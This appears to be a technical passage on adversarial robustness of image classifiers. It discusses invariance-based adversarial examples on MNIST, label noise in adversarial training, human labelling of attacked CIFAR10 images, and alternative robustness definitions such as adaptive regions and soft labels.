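Robust accuracy and adversarial training normally use the corrupted-instance definition. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) points out that under the error-region definition, a classifier that always gives the true class has no adversarial error at any budget. The definition of Suggala and colleagues also assigns no adversarial error to the correct classifier, but it misses the mistake made by the classifier with its boundary at 0. It counts only answers that change when they should stay the same, whereas this classifier keeps its answer when it should change.

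Researchers call an input that exposes this opposite fault an invariance-based adversarial example. Its true class has changed, but the classifier's answer has not.

### Digits that turn into other digits

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) searched for such inputs among the MNIST digits. Largely the same team tested more models and larger budgets in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become strongly robust.

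Their algorithm starts with a test digit, such as an 8. It rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training digits from other classes, and picks the result closest to the 8. For an ℓ∞ attack, it then moves each pixel of the 8 by at most ε towards the other digit. For an ℓ0 attack, which changes only a few pixels, it sorts the differing pixels into clusters and copies only those that seem necessary to change the digit. Successful ℓ0 attacks altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The search doesn't involve the network under attack, so the same images can test any model. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

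Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The table shows how often people put the altered digit in a new class.

| Attack | New class according to people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, by algorithm | 55% |
| ℓ∞ with ε = 0.3, by algorithm | 21% |
| ℓ∞ with ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ with ε = 0.4, by algorithm | 37% |
| ℓ∞ with ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The 55% and 21% probably count every digit whose most common answer changed. When at least 70% of people had to agree on the new class, Jacobsen and colleagues counted only 48% and 14%. (Tramèr and colleagues say the higher ℓ0 figure uses the 70% threshold, but their counts of changed, unchanged and undecided digits then add up to 107 out of 100.) Even the lower figures are a problem for the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, since the fixed label assumes that no digit changes class.

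Tramèr and colleagues then took the digits that had changed class for people and checked how often each model gave the new class.

| Model | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Binary-ABS is a robust model that rounds each pixel to black or white. Rounding cancels most changes smaller than 0.5, which makes a model look very robust, but it can also make an image that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4. Binary-ABS had a published robust accuracy of 60% at ε = 0.4.

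These percentages rest on few images. Only 21 digits changed class at ε = 0.3, so the ordinary network's 33% is seven digits. In the 2019 version of the study, a different ordinary network agreed with people on none of the ℓ∞ images, no better than the robust models. A second experiment by Tramèr and colleagues is more convincing because it changes only the training budget. As they raised the ℓ∞ budget from 0 to 0.4, the trained networks agreed less with people on the changed digits. Even a budget below 0.1 gave lower agreement than ordinary training.

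They also tested a network with a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4 alters its correct answer. On the 100 images the algorithm made within that limit, the network gave the original label for 96% and the label chosen by people for 63%. On the 50 images made by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits. These results don't contradict the proof, which guarantees that the network's answer stays the same even where the correct answer changes.

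### Why one radius cannot suit every change

A smaller ε reduces this problem but leaves the classifier exposed to larger changes that don't affect the class. Jacobsen and colleagues use a photograph labelled as a tennis ball as an example. A nearly invisible change to the whole picture has an ℓ2 size of 24.3, while removing the ball and leaving a strawberry has a size of 23.2. If ε is below 24.3, the classifier gets no protection against the nearly invisible change, but if ε is 24.3 or more, it learns to label the strawberry as a tennis ball.

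Ensuring that the fixed label is never wrong would take a distance under which every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With one, anyone could label any input correctly by copying the class of its nearest labelled example. Perceptual and learned regions can reduce the mismatch, but there is no general reason to expect them to remove it.

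A network can learn these wrong answers and still do well on test data. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial dataset, simplified here to two features. The first feature is +½ or −½ and determines the true class. The second is +1 or −1 and matches the class 99% of the time in the collected data, but hardly at all elsewhere. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.99 can flip the sign of the first feature but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore has a robust accuracy of about 99%, but its answer stays the same when a change of just over ½ to the first feature alters the true class.

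Something similar may happen on MNIST, where the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 and is hard to change with a budget of 0.4. Rotating and shifting the digits during training makes such shortcuts less useful. Networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way agreed with people more often on the changed digits, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

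### Training on both kinds of attack

The most direct remedy is to add altered images whose class has changed to the training data, with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They made 500 such images with the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues, asked ten people to label them, and used the most common answer as the label. They tested each network on 100 digits under an ordinary ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.3 and on 100 digits altered by hand to change their class.

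| Training | Clean accuracy | Ordinary attack | Changed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then changed-class images | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adding the new images after adversarial training undid much of that training's benefit. Training on the new images and the adversarial ones together worked better. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combined training lost about 10 points on ordinary attacks and gained 13 on digits that had changed class. Rauter and colleagues calculate that it beats both ordinary and adversarial training only if between 43% and 90% of the attacks change the true class.

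The new labels had to come from people. When Rauter and colleagues used the algorithm's labels instead, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 17.4% on ordinary attacks and 28.0% on changed digits. Training was also unstable, and stopping earlier would have given 87% and 76%, so the exact size of the compromise is uncertain.

### Small changes as label noise

An attack can make a label less accurate without fully changing the class. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, study images that an attack has made more ambiguous. Suppose a picture is certainly a cat before the attack, but afterward the correct probabilities are 90% cat and 10% other animals. Adversarial training still labels every such picture "cat". Labels drawn from the correct probabilities would be different 10% of the time, so the effect is like having at least 10% wrong labels in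 the training data.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on this label noise. For small budgets and large samples, it is roughly proportional to

ε(1 − q),

where q is the average true probability of the recorded label on the original images. The noise therefore grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the originals. If every original is unmistakable, q is 1 and the bound guarantees no noise at all. The proof first assumes that the adversary attacks the true class probabilities, then extends the result to a trained network that approximates them well.

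Label noise could explain robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall if adversarial training goes on too long. Networks trained on noisy labels first learn the general pattern and later memorise the wrong labels. To test this, Dong and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR10 images, attacked each one once, and trained a network normally on the altered copies. With an attack budget of 16/255, the network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit on the original images, or on copies with random noise as large as 80/255.

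Overfitting in adversarial training also shrank with smaller budgets and with less ambiguous images, as the bound predicts. When a fairly large network trained for more than 1,000 passes over the data, its robust error eventually began to fall again, which usually happens in ordinary training only when many labels are wrong. These results fit the explanation well but don't isolate it, because attacked images also contain patterns chosen to mislead a network. Random noise lacks these patterns, so the two sets of copies differ in more than the accuracy of their labels.

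### Can people still recognise attacked photographs?

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for wrong labels in the standard CIFAR10 test, which uses AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team classified these images and then the clean versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

On average, the three people correctly identified about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 identified 44%. If people would also have recognised the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted for ever larger networks.

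Raters can guess the original label by luck, which makes it hard to say which images have lost their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most people and the network chose the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object. The problem can also arise during training, where a weaker ten-step attack changed one image of a horse so that people might take it for a dog.

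The study probably overstates the attack's effect somewhat, because some images were hard to recognise even before the attack, and people failed to classify more than a tenth of the clean versions correctly. The raters were few and knew the dataset well. The result may also depend on the network under attack, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

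Later evidence on whether attacks change the class that people see is mixed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) argues that some successful attacks at 8/255 do, and that benchmarks should stop treating all of them as failures. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people seldom noticed attacks with small budgets but usually noticed those at 8/255. However, people can notice an attack and still see the original class. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs covered by conspicuous geometric masks and were still right more than 93% of the time.

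There is less doubt that the fixed label can be wrong when the perturbation budget is larger. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 to CIFAR10 images reliably misled people, and they note that some defences had aimed for robustness at 32/255.

### Ignoring attacks that change the true class

The definition of Suggala and colleagues excludes such attacks from the start. In transport terms, it adds a second infinite charge to the feature cost:

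c_x(x, x′) + ∞·1{t(x) ≠ t(x′)}.

The adversary may then move x only to inputs with the same true class. Suggala and colleagues prove that this restriction removes the conflict between clean and robust accuracy when the true class is the most probable one at each input. Any classifier that minimises the clean error plus a multiple of the new adversarial error also has the lowest possible clean error.

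Under the usual definition, they prove the same result only if the most probable class never changes within ε of any input. If it does change, giving enough weight to robustness lowers clean accuracy. In their example, inputs are spread evenly over two squares, one for each class, with a gap of 2 between them, and 30% of the labels are flipped at random. For ℓ∞ budgets up to 1, adversarial training of a linear classifier kept the clean error at 30%, the lowest possible. Beyond 1, the error could rise. Measurements of class separation in image datasets suggest the usual budgets are too small to change the true class, but these measurements only compare original images with each other, so they can't show where the class changes between two images.

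Even under the new definition, a low clean error does not guarantee robustness. Suggala and colleagues construct linear classifiers whose clean error is within two percentage points of the minimum, but which an adversary can fool on at least 95% of inputs without changing the true class. Adversarial training is therefore still necessary, and it now requires t(x′) for every altered input the adversary considers. They suggest asking people or using a separately trained "teacher" network, and leave the algorithm to future work. Asking people about every step of every attack is impractical. An adversary can also fool a teacher network, and the definition would then wrongly exclude some attacks.

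### Regions that differ between examples

*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) instead gives each input x its own region of allowed perturbations, which contains every x′ that is closer to x than to any possible input of a different class. These regions are larger for inputs farther from other classes. The ideal classifier gives an unfamiliar input the class of the nearest input that can occur in the data.

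They prove that this classifier is as accurate within these regions as the best classifier is on clean inputs. Any set of regions that was larger around every input would lose some accuracy. As the number of examples grows, a nearest-neighbour classifier approaches this ideal if the number of neighbours that vote grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples, while their share of the examples shrinks to zero.

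This method assumes that an input has the same true label as the nearest real input, which may be wrong. In the four-point example, the region around −1 contains every x′ below 0, because 0 is halfway between −1 and the nearest point of class +. If the true boundary is at −0.5, the region extends 0.5 past it.

*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) also adapts the region to the distances between classes and trains networks on examples expanded by matching amounts. On small standard datasets, the share of errors within the adapted regions ranged from about 2% to 36%, so fitting the regions to the data didn't make them easy to learn in every case.

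Other methods set the radius according to the network's performance under attack. Max-margin adversarial training, by Ding and colleagues, maximizes the distance from each correctly classified example to the decision boundary. Instance-adaptive adversarial training, by Balaji and colleagues, raises an example's ε while the network still classifies it correctly under attack and lowers ε when the network fails. Neither method takes into account where the true class changes. In the four-point example, a network with its boundary at 0 withstands every attack on −1 with a budget below 1, so setting the radius by the network's performance would allow a radius almost twice the correct one.

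### Softer labels and matching probabilities

Another option is to change the label that training uses inside the region instead of shrinking the region. Dong and colleagues first train a network adversarially in the usual way. They then train a second network on attacked images, with labels that combine the first network's predicted probabilities and the recorded label. An ambiguous image might get the label "80% cat, 20% dog". They use an automatic search on held-out attacked images to set how much to flatten the predictions and how much weight to give them relative to the recorded label. On CIFAR10, the search gave the predictions a weight of 80%.

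The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, at the best point during training and at the end.

| Dataset | Copied labels, best → end | Softened labels, best → end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 47.4% → 41.4% | 49.1% → 48.8% |
| CIFAR100 | 24.8% → 19.8% | 26.4% → 26.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 17.2% → 15.4% | 18.3% → 18.4% |

Softened labels nearly eliminated robust overfitting and raised the best accuracy by one or two points. But they rely on a first network that was trained on copied labels, so where that network is confidently wrong, a second network trained on the softened labels will learn much of the same mistake. The test also scores answers against the original labels, so it can't show whether the second network does better on images whose class has changed.

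Pang and colleagues proposed a more general change in 2022. Let p*(x) be the true class probabilities at x, p(x) the classifier's probabilities, and D a measure of the difference between them. The usual robust objective penalises the largest value of D(p*(x), p(x′)) within the region, which rewards a constant answer. They replace it with

max over x′ in U(x) of D(p*(x′), p(x′)),

which compares the classifier with the truth at the same input. A perfect classifier has zero error under this definition, even if the true class changes inside the region. In the four-point example, the classifier with the correct boundary would score zero and the one with its boundary at 0 would not. This definition therefore catches both kinds of mistake, unlike that of Suggala and colleagues.

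Datasets contain labels only for the original inputs, so p*(x′) is again the difficulty. If D obeys the triangle inequality, the old and new errors at x differ by at most the largest change in the true probabilities within the region. The usual objective is therefore a good substitute when those probabilities barely change, but when they change a lot, training needs information about altered inputs that the original labels don't contain.

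### The case for keeping the label fixed

Every alternative to a fixed label requires a way to find the true class of an altered input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* rejects the error-region definition because labels for such inputs usually don't exist. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) counts an attack on synthetic data only if the true class, which a formula gives, stays the same, but it keeps the original label on real data.

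A fixed label and a fixed region are also easy to state and check. Anyone with the test set, the network and the value of ε can rerun the attack and compare results. A proof of robustness needs an exactly defined region. If the region depended on a teacher network or a panel of raters, two groups could report different scores for the same classifier.

At small budgets, the fixed label is right most of the time. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still use 8/255 on CIFAR10, and write that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. The results of Bartoldson and colleagues support this for most images, but not all. Of the 2,629 attacked images that defeated their network, 1,902 were still valid, so wrong labels account for at most about 28% of its failures. The share is probably much smaller for ordinary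 networks, which fail on nearly every image at this budget.

The argument for keeping the label fixed weakens as budgets grow and networks improve. At ε = 0.4 on MNIST, a person with an image editor could change the class of most digits. On CIFAR10, two leading networks may differ by less than a percentage point in robust accuracy, while invalid images make up about 7% of the test. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that people identify and remove these images, which raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. But AutoAttack produces different images for each network, so a list of invalid images made for one network may not apply to another.
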